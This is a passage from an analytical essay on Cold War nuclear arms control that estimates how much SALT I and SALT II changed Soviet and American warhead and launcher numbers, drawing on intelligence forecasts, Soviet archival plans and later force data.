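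This method can rule out arsenals that would have been physically impossible to build, and it relies on evidence that satellites can see. It is poor at predicting what governments would have chosen to build, since they seldom build all they can. The Soviet Union, for example, deployed missiles more slowly in the 1970s than in the late 1960s.

Estimates of capacity also change. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) projected a Soviet force unconstrained by SALT II that was a few thousand warheads smaller than the agencies had projected a year earlier, after analysts reassessed Soviet requirements, production capacity and nuclear materials. Soviet limits had not changed in that year, yet the revision was about as large as the effect some people credit to a whole treaty.

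### Soviet plans, archives and memoirs

A government's own plans are more direct evidence, because they record what officials meant to build. For Soviet plans, historians had to wait for the archives. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1990. Kataev kept copies of official documents and his own notes, including yearly figures for each type of missile.

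American officials in the late 1970s feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. Much of that fear came from forecasts of how many warheads the Soviet land-based missiles would carry. The 1974 estimate's high projection was 14,000 by the mid-1980s. According to Podvig, Soviet planners were aiming for 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and planned to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. They kept to this total even as they changed which missiles would carry the warheads.

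Multiplying the missiles in the Kataev papers by their warheads gives about 6,100 land-based warheads in 1985 and about 6,300 in 1988. Some older missiles carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately, and counting each of those gives about 6,500 in both years. The table below uses 6,300 and shows how much the apparent treaty effect depends on the source of the baseline.

| Source of the baseline | Soviet land-based warheads in the 1980s | Apparent treaty effect |
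|---|---|---|
| American estimate of 1974, high | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| American estimate of 1974, low | about 7,000 | 700 |
| American estimates of 1975–79 | 6,500 to 9,000 | 200 to 2,700 |
| American estimates of 1981–82, for 1988 | about 10,000 | 3,700 |
| Soviet plans | 6,200 to 6,500 | −100 to 200 |

Only the 1981–82 estimates in this table forecast the forces the Soviet Union would have if it ignored SALT II. The projections of the 1970s mostly took the SALT ceiling on launchers as given, so they are not baselines for a world without any treaty, although people use them that way to show what arms control prevented. Even the low projection from 1974 exceeded what the Soviet Union deployed on land.

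Podvig concludes that internal factors, such as the cost of converting silos and the need to give each design bureau some work, limited the Soviet missile programme, and that arms control did not necessarily do so. The Soviet plans are strong evidence against the high American baselines but weaker evidence that the treaties did nothing. Soviet leaders settled the outline of the plan in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the SALT I talks were already under way, so they may have assumed a ceiling on silos. If so, using the plan as a baseline would understate the treaties' effect.

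Plans also change for reasons that have nothing to do with treaties. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union expected to have about 260 Temp-2S mobile missiles by 1985, and it agreed to give them up during the SALT II negotiations. Podvig reports that the missile was unsatisfactory, so Moscow might well have dropped it anyway. An estimate based only on the plan could therefore overstate the treaty's effect. In 1985 the Soviet Union also planned to strengthen all its missile silos to the highest standard during the 1990s, and it appears never to have done so, although no treaty prevented it.

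The same caution applies to American budget requests. The armed services usually ask for more than they get, so it would be wrong to count the whole difference between a request and the final force as the effect of a treaty signed in the same year.

Memoirs and interviews can explain why officials made a decision, which tables of missiles cannot, but their errors are hard to predict. A retired negotiator may exaggerate what the treaty achieved, a missile designer may exaggerate how much it harmed the country, and a general may prefer to remember his own side's plans as defensive. In the early 1990s the Pentagon paid for interviews with senior Soviet officers, who said that their country had not sought the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. Podvig thought that such testimony needed support from documents. He found it in missile test records, which showed that Soviet warheads typically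 missed by 350 to 400 metres, compared with American estimates of 220 to 280.

### Weapons and states that no treaty limited

A historian can look at forces that grew or shrank without treaty limits, instead of asking what the Soviet Union would have done. The two most natural cases are the American stockpile of shorter-range weapons and the Chinese arsenal.

The number of American nonstrategic warheads fell by 53 percent between 1967 and 1986, although SALT did not cover them and the INF Treaty was not signed until 1987. The United States therefore cut nearly 10,000 warheads during the Cold War without a treaty requiring it. This refutes the claim that nuclear arsenals shrink only when an agreement requires it.

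It is much weaker evidence about strategic weapons. The American strategic stockpile grew from 12,409 to 14,482 warheads over the same years. If strategic warheads would also have fallen by 53 percent without SALT, the baseline for 1986 would be about 5,900 and the treaty effect about −8,600. SALT would then be responsible for more than half of the American strategic stockpile, which nobody believes. The two kinds of weapon served different purposes, and the armed services could lose interest in nuclear artillery while still wanting more warheads on submarines.

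The comparison also assumes that SALT did not affect the weapons it left unrestricted, which would be wrong if the balloon theory is right. If SALT had pushed money and nuclear material into shorter-range weapons, their number should have risen, or at least fallen more slowly. It more than halved, so the case gives the theory no obvious support, at least for this part of the arsenal, though the theory could still be right about submarine and bomber weapons.

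China is better evidence of what a whole country does without treaty limits. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and has never signed a treaty capping its arsenal. It kept its force small for decades and is now expanding it.

China's long period of restraint shows that a nuclear state with powerful enemies does not necessarily build as many weapons as it can, which counts against any baseline drawn from factory capacity. Its later expansion shows that restraint without a treaty can end whenever the government changes its mind. Someone who looked only at the first few decades would have concluded that China didn't need a limit.

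Neither period shows what the Soviet Union would have done. China was much poorer for most of this time, and it had different ideas about what nuclear weapons were for. The treaties also had some influence on China, even though they did not limit its forces. Until 2002 the ABM Treaty limited American missile defences, which made it easier for China to rely on a small force, since a few missiles would probably get through. If the ABM Treaty helped keep the Chinese force small, using China as the no-treaty case would make the American-Soviet treaties look less useful than they were.

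Comparing more countries helps only to a limited extent, because some rivals with no limits on their arsenals build steadily while others wait for decades. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, compared pairs of nuclear rivals since 1949 using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions present when an outcome occurs. He reports that India and Pakistan were seeking both more and better weapons, with only modest agreements between them, and that Washington and Beijing had held very little official discussion of nuclear restraint.

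Bonin argues that whether rivals agree to limits depends on the balance of military forces, the intensity of the rivalry, and how similarly the two sides think about nuclear weapons. All three probably also affect how many weapons the rivals build, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the limits themselves. If pairs of rivals with treaties turned out to build less than pairs without them, the cause might be the treaties or the conditions that made them possible.

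### Statistical models of arms races

The best-known model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also studied the causes of war. In his model, a country's forces grow when its rival's forces are large, shrink under the weight of their own cost, and change by a fixed amount each year because of grievances or ambitions. In symbols, with A and B as the two countries' forces:

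yearly change in A = k × B − a × A + g

Here k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, a measures how much the burden of its own forces holds it back, and g is the fixed amount. A second equation does the same for B. To test a treaty's effect, a researcher can add a term, −t, that applies only after the treaty takes effect. If t is clearly above zero, the country built less after the treaty than its earlier pattern would predict.

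This method makes the baseline explicit, because the researcher runs the equations forward with t set to zero to estimate the force without the treaty. It also models how each side reacts to the other, which the American intelligence forecasts seldom did.

But t includes the effects of everything that changed at the same time as the treaty. When SALT I took effect in 1972, relations between the two countries were improving, and the Soviet Union was about to deploy its first missiles with independently aimed warheads. A government that is about to put several warheads on each missile has less need for new launchers. Unless the researcher added a separate term for the new missiles, t could therefore include a slowdown in launcher building that they caused. Two countries and a few decades of yearly figures don't provide enough data to add many such terms.

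Fearon shows that the problem is general. Researchers who interpret a statistical result as causal have to assume that the causes left out of their model would not have differed systematically if the cases had been different in the respect under study. For SALT I, they have to assume that nothing else that drove Soviet building would have been systematically different if the two countries had not signed. This is the same cotenability rule, and more data can make an estimate more precise but cannot remove the need for the assumption.

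The Soviet figures are also uncertain because outsiders had to estimate them. A CIA assessment from the early 1980s, also in Garthoff's collection, found that annual Soviet military spending had nearly doubled in real terms since 1965 and that the overall pace of the buildup had stayed steady despite the SALT agreements. If accurate, this suggests that SALT did not reduce the Soviet Union's total military effort. SALT could still have affected missiles, because the total also covered about five million soldiers and sailors and a large conventional army, and Moscow could have moved any money it saved on silos to other forces. The CIA was also overestimating the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation in those years.

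## Did the 1972 SALT I agreement slow the growth of offensive forces?

Without SALT I, the Soviet Union would probably have built between zero and a few hundred more missile launchers. The agreement did little to slow the growth in warheads, because both countries were free to put several on each missile. In 1970 each side had proposed a ban on such missiles, and a working ban could have prevented far more warheads than the launcher freeze did.

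### What the agreement froze

SALT I limited offensive weapons through the Interim Agreement, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. It was to last five years while their governments negotiated a permanent agreement. Under its first article, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, neither side could start building fixed launchers for land-based ICBMs after 1 July 1972, but each could finish those it had already begun.

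The Soviet ceiling came from adding the land-based launchers in service to those under construction. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972), the National Intelligence Estimate written a few months after the signing, lists 1,527 in service and 91 under construction on 1 October, for a total of 1,618. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history of the talks based on American archives, gives the ceiling as 1,607.

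| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

SALT I let the Soviet Union go above 740 submarine missile tubes, up to 950 on 62 modern submarines, if it dismantled one older launcher for each extra tube. Its 209 old land-based launchers, for SS-7 and SS-8 missiles, were enough to bring the total to 949. Moscow could therefore replace all its obsolete land-based missiles with submarine missiles, which are much harder to destroy. Of the 209 launchers, 134 stood on unprotected sites, and the CIA had evidence that the Soviets were already shutting some of them down.

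The agreement did not limit warheads, bombers, or mobile land-based missiles, although the United States declared that it would regard deploying mobile missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. Both sides could put new missiles in old silos as long as they did not enlarge a silo by more than 15 percent.

### Would the Soviet Union have built more launchers?

The United States had added no missile launchers since 1967, while the Soviet Union had more than doubled its land-based launchers. The United States therefore gave up no launchers by accepting a freeze, which stopped the Soviet Union from adding more. In testimony on the agreements reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a witness summarised the supporters' view that the Soviet Union would have many more launchers than the United States, but that the balance was still better than it would have been without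 an agreement.

The 1972 intelligence estimate tests that claim only indirectly, because all five of its projections assumed that the freeze would last until 1980. But the analysts did estimate what Moscow could add if the freeze lapsed in mid-1977 and Moscow had prepared in advance. By mid-1980 it might have 120 more large missiles, 400 more small ones and 300 mobile ones. That is one of four possible baselines for land-based launchers.

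| Assumption about Soviet building without the freeze | Extra land-based launchers |
|---|---|
| The pace of 1967–69 continues to the end of 1979 | nearly 1,200 |
| The CIA's fastest case, for three years after a lapse in 1977 | up to 820 |
| The pace of construction in 1972 continues for five years | about 230 |
| The Soviet Union has built all the silos it wants | 0 |

The third row is a rough calculation. The analysts assumed that a silo took two years to build, so 91 launchers under construction implies about 45 finished each year.

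The evidence favours the last two rows. The CIA judged in 1972 that the big missile deployments of the 1960s had "run their course" and that the Soviet effort was shifting to quality. The Soviet Union had stopped deploying the SS-9, its largest missile, in 1970. The Kataev papers, the Soviet records that Podvig used, show the same levelling off, with 1,254 land-based missiles in 1970, 1,308 in 1971 and 1,293 in 1972, excluding the oldest types. The caveat about the Soviet warhead plans applies here too, because the talks opened in November 1969, before the levelling off.

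The submarine ceiling had even less effect during the agreement's five years. The Soviet Union had 44 modern missile submarines in service or under construction in October 1972, and the analysts expected its yards to finish about seven a year. In most of their projections, the Soviets would need the rest of the decade to reach the permitted number, so lifting the limit in 1977 would have changed little before 1980.

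Extra launchers would also have increased the Soviet warhead total by less than the number they carried. In the CIA's fastest case, the missiles on the extra launchers would have carried about 2,200 warheads, with six on each large missile, three on each small one and one on each mobile one. But the analysts thought that building so fast would force the Soviets to stop refitting their existing silos with new missiles. Three years of refitting, at the rate in one of the likelier projections, would have added about 1,200 warheads. On these figures, ending the freeze would have produced a net gain of about 1,000 warheads by 1980, even in the fastest case.

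The freeze may have had a more temporary effect by slowing the refitting. A country that can dig new silos can keep its old missiles ready while it installs the new ones. With new silos banned, the Soviet Union had to take existing silos out of service to refit them, for about a year each by the analysts' estimate. The Kataev figures dip to 1,166 missiles in 1974 before rising to 1,416 in 1976. Even this dip may not be an effect of the freeze, since Podvig reports that two of the three new Soviet missiles were meant for modified versions of existing silos, and their development began in 1969 and 1970.

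### How warheads multiplied under the freeze

The agreement allowed very different numbers of missile warheads. All five forces projected in 1972 for mid-1977 complied with it. They ranged from 2,041 to 2,225 launchers and bombers, a difference of 9 percent, and from 2,095 to 3,721 missile warheads, a difference of 78 percent.

Unlike the later American forecasts, all five projections underestimated the number of Soviet land-based warheads. The highest was 2,715 in mid-1977. Multiplying the missiles in the Kataev papers by the warheads each carried, and counting as one any cluster whose warheads could not be aimed separately, gives about 2,500 for 1976 and 3,150 for 1977. The analysts had assumed three warheads on each new small missile, but those missiles carried four or six. The large missile carried eight, while most of the projections were based on six.

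Soviet deployed strategic warheads rose from 2,550 in 1972 to 6,700 in 1979, an increase of 4,150. Assuming the Soviet Union had filled its ceiling of 2,358 missile launchers by 1979 and kept its roughly 145 bombers, it had added 315 launchers and bombers since October 1972, or 14 percent, while the average load had risen from about 1.2 warheads to 2.7. The extra launchers account for about 370 of the new warheads at the 1972 load and about 840 at the 1979 load. The remaining 80 to 90 percent of the growth came from more warheads per launcher.

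All the growth in American missile warheads came from putting more warheads on each missile, and the agreement did not interrupt what Washington had planned. The 1972 estimate listed the American forces already programmed for mid-1977 as about 7,000 missile warheads and 3,500 bomber weapons. In 1979 the United States had 7,232 missile warheads and about 3,600 bomber weapons. Those programmes may have taken the coming agreement into account, but they included refitting 550 land-based missiles and 31 submarines with MIRVs, which had begun before the signing.

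The critics' case rests on this growth and on the size of the new Soviet missiles. American negotiators had wanted to stop Moscow from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, and proposed a dividing line of 79 cubic metres. The Soviets refused, saying that both sides knew what the words meant, so the United States declared its own definition. The agreement limited how much silos could be enlarged, but this did not keep much larger missiles out of them. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to replace the SS-11 with the SS-19, which was over 60 percent larger in volume, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979). An official Department of Defense history describes the new missiles, which were larger, more accurate and armed with MIRVs, as an emerging threat to the American Minuteman force. Paul Nitze, who had been a member of the American delegation, later published charts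 that predicted immense Soviet superiority in missile payload within a decade. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter from a study of his career, concludes that SALT I failed to stop the Soviet buildup.

The Heritage Foundation also compares what officials promised in 1972 with what happened. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, said the agreement had slowed the momentum of Soviet deployments, and the Pentagon's research director expected the launcher limit to slow the development of Soviet capabilities. Both were wrong about warheads. But Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, correctly predicted that in the next five years the Soviet Union would come nowhere near being able to destroy 95 percent of American land-based missiles. By Podvig's calculation, Soviet missiles in 1991 had barely reached the silo-destroying ability that American intelligence had credited them with a decade earlier. Henry Kissinger,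 Nixon's national security adviser, also correctly predicted that the United States would keep its lead in total warheads during the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

Most of the growth in warheads cannot be blamed on the freeze either, because both sides would very probably have deployed MIRVs without the agreement. President Johnson had authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, mainly as a way through Soviet missile defences, and the new Soviet missiles were in development by 1970. Kieninger concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race, as the balloon theory would predict, and the freeze could have moved some effort from silos to warheads. But that shift cannot have been larger than the silo building that the freeze prevented, which was small.

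### The MIRV ban that failed

The two governments had a chance to limit warheads before the buildup. A ban on testing MIRVs was easier to check than a ban on deploying them, because satellites and radar could observe test flights, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a tested missile carried. Any ban therefore had to come before either side had tested enough to trust the weapon. The United States first tested a MIRV in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more in the following year.

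Smith, who also ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed in 1969 that both sides "stop where we are". His plan would have frozen launchers and banned MIRVs, mobile missiles and missile defences. He warned that limits with gaps would lead the two sides to "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of 400 large missiles, for a total of 3,200. By 1978–79 the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 warheads on land-based missiles with MIRVs, very close to the predicted total, but they were spread across almost 500 missiles of three types.

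Nixon did not let Smith put the plan to the Soviets. He also barred Smith from exploring their views on MIRVs at the first meetings in Helsinki that winter, and the Soviet delegation did not raise the subject. When formal negotiations opened in Vienna in April 1970, the two sides proposed MIRV bans that left out different stages of the work.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
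| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each proposal favored the side that made it. The United States had already tested MIRVs, so its own terms would have let it keep producing a proven weapon while preventing the Soviet Union from developing one. The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and without inspectors the United States could not have reliably checked the ban on production.

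Kieninger argues that the White House designed its offer of a MIRV ban to fail. Congress wanted a ban, and the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. In his account, Kissinger added on-site inspections because he knew that Moscow would refuse them, then left production out of the ban to make sure that the offer would be rejected. Nixon and Kissinger hoped that MIRVs would restore an American advantage. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), other recent scholars also see American policy in SALT as far more competitive than the older view of arms control suggests.

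A better American offer might still have failed. Kieninger calls Nixon's first months a unique chance to stop the arms race, but he concedes nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's plan, and his sources are American. The Soviet evidence is mixed. Soviet leaders wanted to limit missile defences, which would have removed the main public justification for American MIRVs. They were also behind in MIRV technology, so they had reason to accept a ban that stopped the United States first. But Podvig shows that in the late 1960s and early 1970s they chose multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, so that enough of their force would survive an attack. A ban on both sides' MIRVs would have made those silos safer, but Moscow would have had to give up missiles its design bureaus were already working on. The head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, dissenting from parts of the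 1972 estimate, thought the Soviets would continue weapons research whatever the United States did.

An agreement to ban MIRVs was plausible in 1969, though probably less likely than not, and much less plausible a year later. In early 1969 neither side had a proven MIRV, and even Laird agreed that June that a ban was in the American interest, though he changed his mind by the autumn. By April 1970 the United States was four months from putting its first MIRV missiles on alert, and a test ban would have locked in its lead.

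A successful MIRV ban could have left the two countries with about 8,000 fewer warheads in 1979, almost half of the 17,500 they had deployed by then. With one warhead on each of its 1,710 missiles, the United States would have had about 5,500 fewer, and the Soviet Union would have had at least 2,500 fewer on land. The total is an upper estimate, because both sides could have put more weapons on bombers and, without a launcher freeze, could also have built more missiles. A ban might also have collapsed after a few years and only delayed the growth.

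If the chance of a lasting ban in 1969 was only one in four, and bombers and other substitutes would have made up for half of the 8,000 warheads, the ban would still have prevented about 1,000 warheads on average. The launcher freeze prevented that many by 1980 only if the Soviet Union would otherwise have built silos as fast as it could.

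## How much larger would the arsenals have been without SALT II?

SALT I left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, was the first agreement to limit the number of missiles that carried MIRVs. Historians have better evidence about the effect of SALT II than of SALT I, because American analysts forecast the Soviet force of the 1990s both with and without the limits, and the limits lapsed soon afterwards. Official forecasts of the limits' effect ranged from none to about 6,000 fewer Soviet warheads by 1996. The two countries' actions up to 1990 fit the bottom of that range.

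### The limits

SALT II had four main limits, and each one included the weapons counted in the one before.

| Weapons counted | Limit |
|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 |
| Those, plus launchers for submarine missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Those, plus bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Those, plus all other missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,250 |

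A country that filled each limit in turn could have 820 land-based and 380 submarine-launched missiles with MIRVs, 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and 930 other missiles and bombers. It could also have fewer MIRVs on land and more at sea. The treaty allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, with at most ten warheads. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type.

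The limit on warheads per missile mattered most for the Soviet SS-18, which was held to ten but could have carried far more. During the negotiations Pentagon analysts calculated that it could carry 25 to 40, according to *Taunting Pandora* (1984), a Federation of American Scientists study that argued for keeping the limits. Across 308 missiles, that would have added between 4,600 and 9,200 warheads, which partly supports the Carter administration's claim during the ratification debate that the Soviet threat would be significantly greater without SALT. The Federation thought 14 warheads per missile more likely, which would have added about 1,200. The Joint Chiefs of Staff testified that the treaty's effect on the American programme would be only "nominal", so supporters could present it as a limit on Soviet forces that barely constrained the United States.

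The Senate never approved the treaty, and Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut existing agreements as long as Moscow showed the same restraint. The Soviet Union never cut its total to 2,250, as the treaty would have required had it taken effect. Instead it retired old weapons to stay within 2,504, roughly its total when the talks ended, according to *Forgoing SALT*, a Congressional Budget Office staff paper (Dombey, 1986).

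### What the limits did before they lapsed

Between 1979 and 1986 SALT II probably removed few weapons from either force. The clearest American case came in 1985, when the seventh Trident submarine began its sea trials and would have put the United States over the limit of 1,200 missiles with MIRVs. Reagan ordered the Navy to dismantle one older Poseidon submarine, according to *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1986 yearbook. A Poseidon submarine carried 16 missiles with ten warheads each, so the limits removed 160 American warheads. The United States had made room for the first six Tridents under the SALT I totals by giving up Polaris submarines it had already withdrawn and 52 old Titan missiles.

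The Soviet Union reached the limit on land-based MIRVs sooner. In 1983 it put 30 SS-19 missiles into old SS-11 silos, which brought it to 818 of the 820 launchers allowed. The Federation of American Scientists credits the treaty with stopping it there. Each conversion replaced a missile carrying one separately aimed warhead with a missile carrying six, so three more years at the same pace would have added about 450 warheads by the end of 1986.

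That figure is zero if Moscow had already finished the buildup it planned. The Soviet plans in the Kataev papers suggest it had, because they called for no further growth in land-based warheads during the rest of the 1980s. Soviet negotiators may have secured a limit that matched their plan. Even if the treaty deserves full credit for both cases, it had prevented only about 600 warheads by the end of 1986, when the two countries had deployed more than 22,000.

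The limits also left plenty of room for growth. According to Dombey, each side had added about 2,000 warheads since 1982 while observing them.

### The intelligence forecasts of 1986

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then asked the intelligence agencies how large the Soviet force could become without it. They responded with the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986), dated 3 September.

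The Joint Chiefs required the analysts to assume that the limits would disappear in 1987, that Moscow would see little prospect of new limits on offensive weapons, and that both sides would keep to the ABM Treaty. The analysts also assumed that Moscow would choose to expand beyond the growth the limits allowed. The treaty effects in the table below are the differences between their two projections.

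| Date | Soviet warheads within the limits | Soviet warheads without the limits | Implied treaty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 0 |
| 1990 | about 12,000 | 12,000 to 14,000 | 0 to 2,000 |
| 1996, if Moscow chose to expand | 14,000 to 15,000 | 16,000 to 20,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| 1996, if it did not | 14,000 to 15,000 | much the same | about 0 |

The range of 1,000 to 6,000 is probably too wide. Soviet factories that ran late without the limits would presumably also have run late with them, so it is better to subtract the low estimate with limits from the low estimate without them, and do the same for the high estimates. This gives 2,000 to 5,000, with a midpoint of 3,500.

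The effect is small in 1990 because the growth expected by then came mostly from weapons already entering service. New submarines, bombers and land-based missiles carried many more warheads than the old ones, and Moscow could deploy these new weapons within the limits by retiring old launchers. Without the limits it could also have kept the old launchers, but that would not have added much over four years.

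By 1996 the difference would have been accumulating for ten years. The analysts thought that if the Soviet Union expanded its arsenal, it would keep older missiles with MIRVs while deploying new ones, and would put several warheads on the SS-25, a small mobile missile that then carried one. The range is also wider, from 16,000 to 20,000, and that gap comes from uncertainty about Soviet industry rather than from the treaty. The analysts got the low figure by assuming that new weapons would arrive as late and in as small numbers as was reasonable to expect, and the high figure by assuming the opposite.

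The analysts doubted that the Soviet Union would reach the top of the range. Going past 20,000 would have meant taking nuclear material from other weapons, cutting the electricity output of Soviet nuclear plants, or both. Even trying to approach that level would have interfered with Moscow's plan to modernise industry. They also wrote that the Soviet Union would not necessarily expand at all, since the 14,000 or 15,000 warheads it could have within the limits seemed "more than enough to meet reasonable military requirements".

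The analysts did not expect every kind of weapon to increase without the limits. Their low estimate for the expanded force included 145 bombers able to carry cruise missiles, compared with 160 within the limits. It also included 45 fewer mobile missile launchers than the force within the limits, because some mobile missiles would have carried several warheads. They expected Soviet missile accuracy to improve by the same amount in either case, because neither SALT agreement limited accuracy.

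Other forecasts of the same period gave the Soviet Union quite different forces for the mid-1990s.

| Source | Within the limits | Without the limits |
|---|---|---|
| CIA testimony, June 1985 | not given | 16,000 to 21,000 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, April 1986 | over 14,000 | 16,000 to 19,000 |
| Pentagon's public report, 1986 | over 15,000 | over 20,000 |

The third row comes from *Nuclear Force Operations*, a chapter of *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's annual public survey of Soviet forces. In 1984, the Federation of American Scientists made a much higher projection, that the Soviet Union could have as many as 30,000 warheads. Its analysts assumed that Moscow would add new submarines and missiles and retire hardly any old ones, and they acknowledged that this was at the high end of the possibilities.

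Supporters of the treaty needed forecasts of a large unconstrained Soviet force to show what the limits were preventing, while officials who wanted to drop the limits needed lower forecasts. Those officials served in an administration that usually emphasised the Soviet threat. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress in June 1986 that leaving SALT would not fundamentally affect the size of either side's force. The administration argued that the weak Soviet economy and the existing balance of forces ruled out a major buildup. This did not contradict the September assessment, in which the agencies assumed that Moscow wanted to expand.

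### What a Soviet expansion would have cost the United States

Dombey wrote her paper for the House Armed Services Committee, some of whose members feared that leaving SALT II would speed up the arms race. Within the SALT II limits, she expected American warheads to grow from about 10,500 in 1986 to a peak of about 13,700 in 1996. The Soviet Union would have about 1,600 more, or 15,300.

For the case without limits, she took the top of the range in the CIA's 1985 testimony and worked out a matching force of 21,100 warheads. That implies the treaty kept the Soviet arsenal 5,800 warheads smaller. She presented the 21,100 figure as an upper bound and wrote that it was no more probable than no Soviet expansion. To reach it, the Soviet Union would have had to add about 1,000 warheads a year for ten years, roughly 50% faster than in the early 1980s.

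According to her lists of missiles, about 1,550 of the additional warheads would have been on 258 older SS-19 missiles that the limits would have forced Moscow to retire. Another 1,500 would have been on 150 additional mobile SS-24 missiles with ten warheads each, and about 440 would have come from putting three warheads on some SS-25s. The remaining 2,300 or so would have been mostly on submarines.

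The two largest items are both doubtful. To keep old SS-19s in service, Moscow would have had to decide they were worth moving into weaker silos. The SS-24 was still in testing, and the State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented from the April 1986 estimate because it thought the programme's future was unclear.

Dombey's projection within the limits also departs from the treaty as signed. She assumed that Moscow would observe the launcher limits but put 14 warheads on each new SS-18, which the full treaty did not allow. Holding these missiles to ten warheads would have cut the projected force by about 1,200 warheads and raised the treaty effect to about 7,000 warheads.

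Without further purchases, the United States would have had 14,200 warheads in 1996, about 6,900 fewer than the expanded Soviet force. Dombey estimated the cost of closing the gap. Building 36 more Trident submarines, each carrying 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, would have cost about $94 billion in 1987 prices, but the only shipyard that built Tridents was producing one a year and could not have finished 36 by the mid-1990s. Putting 867 MX missiles in existing silos would have cost about $27 billion but left much of the American force exposed to a first strike.

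If both countries had reached 21,100 warheads, they would have had 42,200 between them in 1996, instead of 29,000 within the limits. The difference of 13,200 is the largest effect that Dombey's projections can support. It would have required Moscow to expand as far as the CIA thought plausible and Washington to match every warhead, and she made no prediction about either.

She also looked at whether American weapons would survive an attack. She assumed a force of 500 of the small, single-warhead mobile missiles that the United States was planning. Since Soviet planners would not know where each missile was, they would have to cover the whole deployment area with explosions. By 1996, close to 50 percent of the missiles (about 220) would survive if the Soviet force stayed within the limits, but under 15 percent (about 65) would survive if it expanded.

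The United States could have protected the missiles in other ways, which weakens this argument for the treaty. Buying enough extra missiles to keep at least 250 safe from the larger Soviet force would have cost $73 billion, but spreading the 500 missiles over about twice the area would have cost only $2 billion. The Soviet attack would also have been wasteful, using about 8,500 warheads to destroy 435 missiles.

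The effect on the whole American force was even smaller. Dombey calculated that after an attack with some warning, the United States would have about 9,800 surviving warheads in 1996 if the Soviet Union expanded, and about 9,300 if both sides kept to the limits. The number was slightly higher without the limits because the United States could have kept more old submarines. Dombey assumed that the United States would have paid for measures such as the wider dispersal of mobile missiles. If it had, a Soviet buildup of several thousand warheads would have done little to weaken deterrence, though some analysts thought that a visible Soviet lead would have mattered politically.

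### What both sides did after the limits lapsed

*131st Bomber Game Plan*, a memo by Reagan's national security adviser, Poindexter, summarised the president's reasons for leaving SALT II, which were that the Senate had never ratified the treaty, that it would have expired anyway, and that the Soviet Union had violated it. The main charge concerned the SS-25, which Washington considered a second new type of land-based missile and Moscow called a version of an older one. The Federation of American Scientists thought the available evidence did not settle the matter, and pointed out that none of the alleged violations broke the main numerical limits.

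The United States exceeded the combined limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with cruise missiles on 28 November 1986, when its 131st B-52 converted to carry cruise missiles arrived at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas. It already had 1,190 missiles with MIRVs. Reagan chose not to retire any weapons to compensate. A separate *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* had told him that waiting until late in the year carried no significant military penalty.

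Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called the B-52 deployment a "major mistake", the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported. The Soviet government had already said it would not consider itself bound by the limits if the United States broke them. But a Soviet official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts* said nothing fatal would happen to Soviet security and "there is no reason for us to hurry up with any action".

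The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists the American force of September 1990, using the data the two governments exchanged for START I. Sorting that force into the SALT II categories shows how it compared with that treaty's limits. The comparison is approximate because the two treaties counted some weapons differently.

| SALT II category | Limit | American force, September 1990 |
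|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 550 |
| Those, plus submarine missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,222 |
| Those, plus bombers with cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,411 |
| All missiles and heavy bombers | 2,250 | 2,246 |

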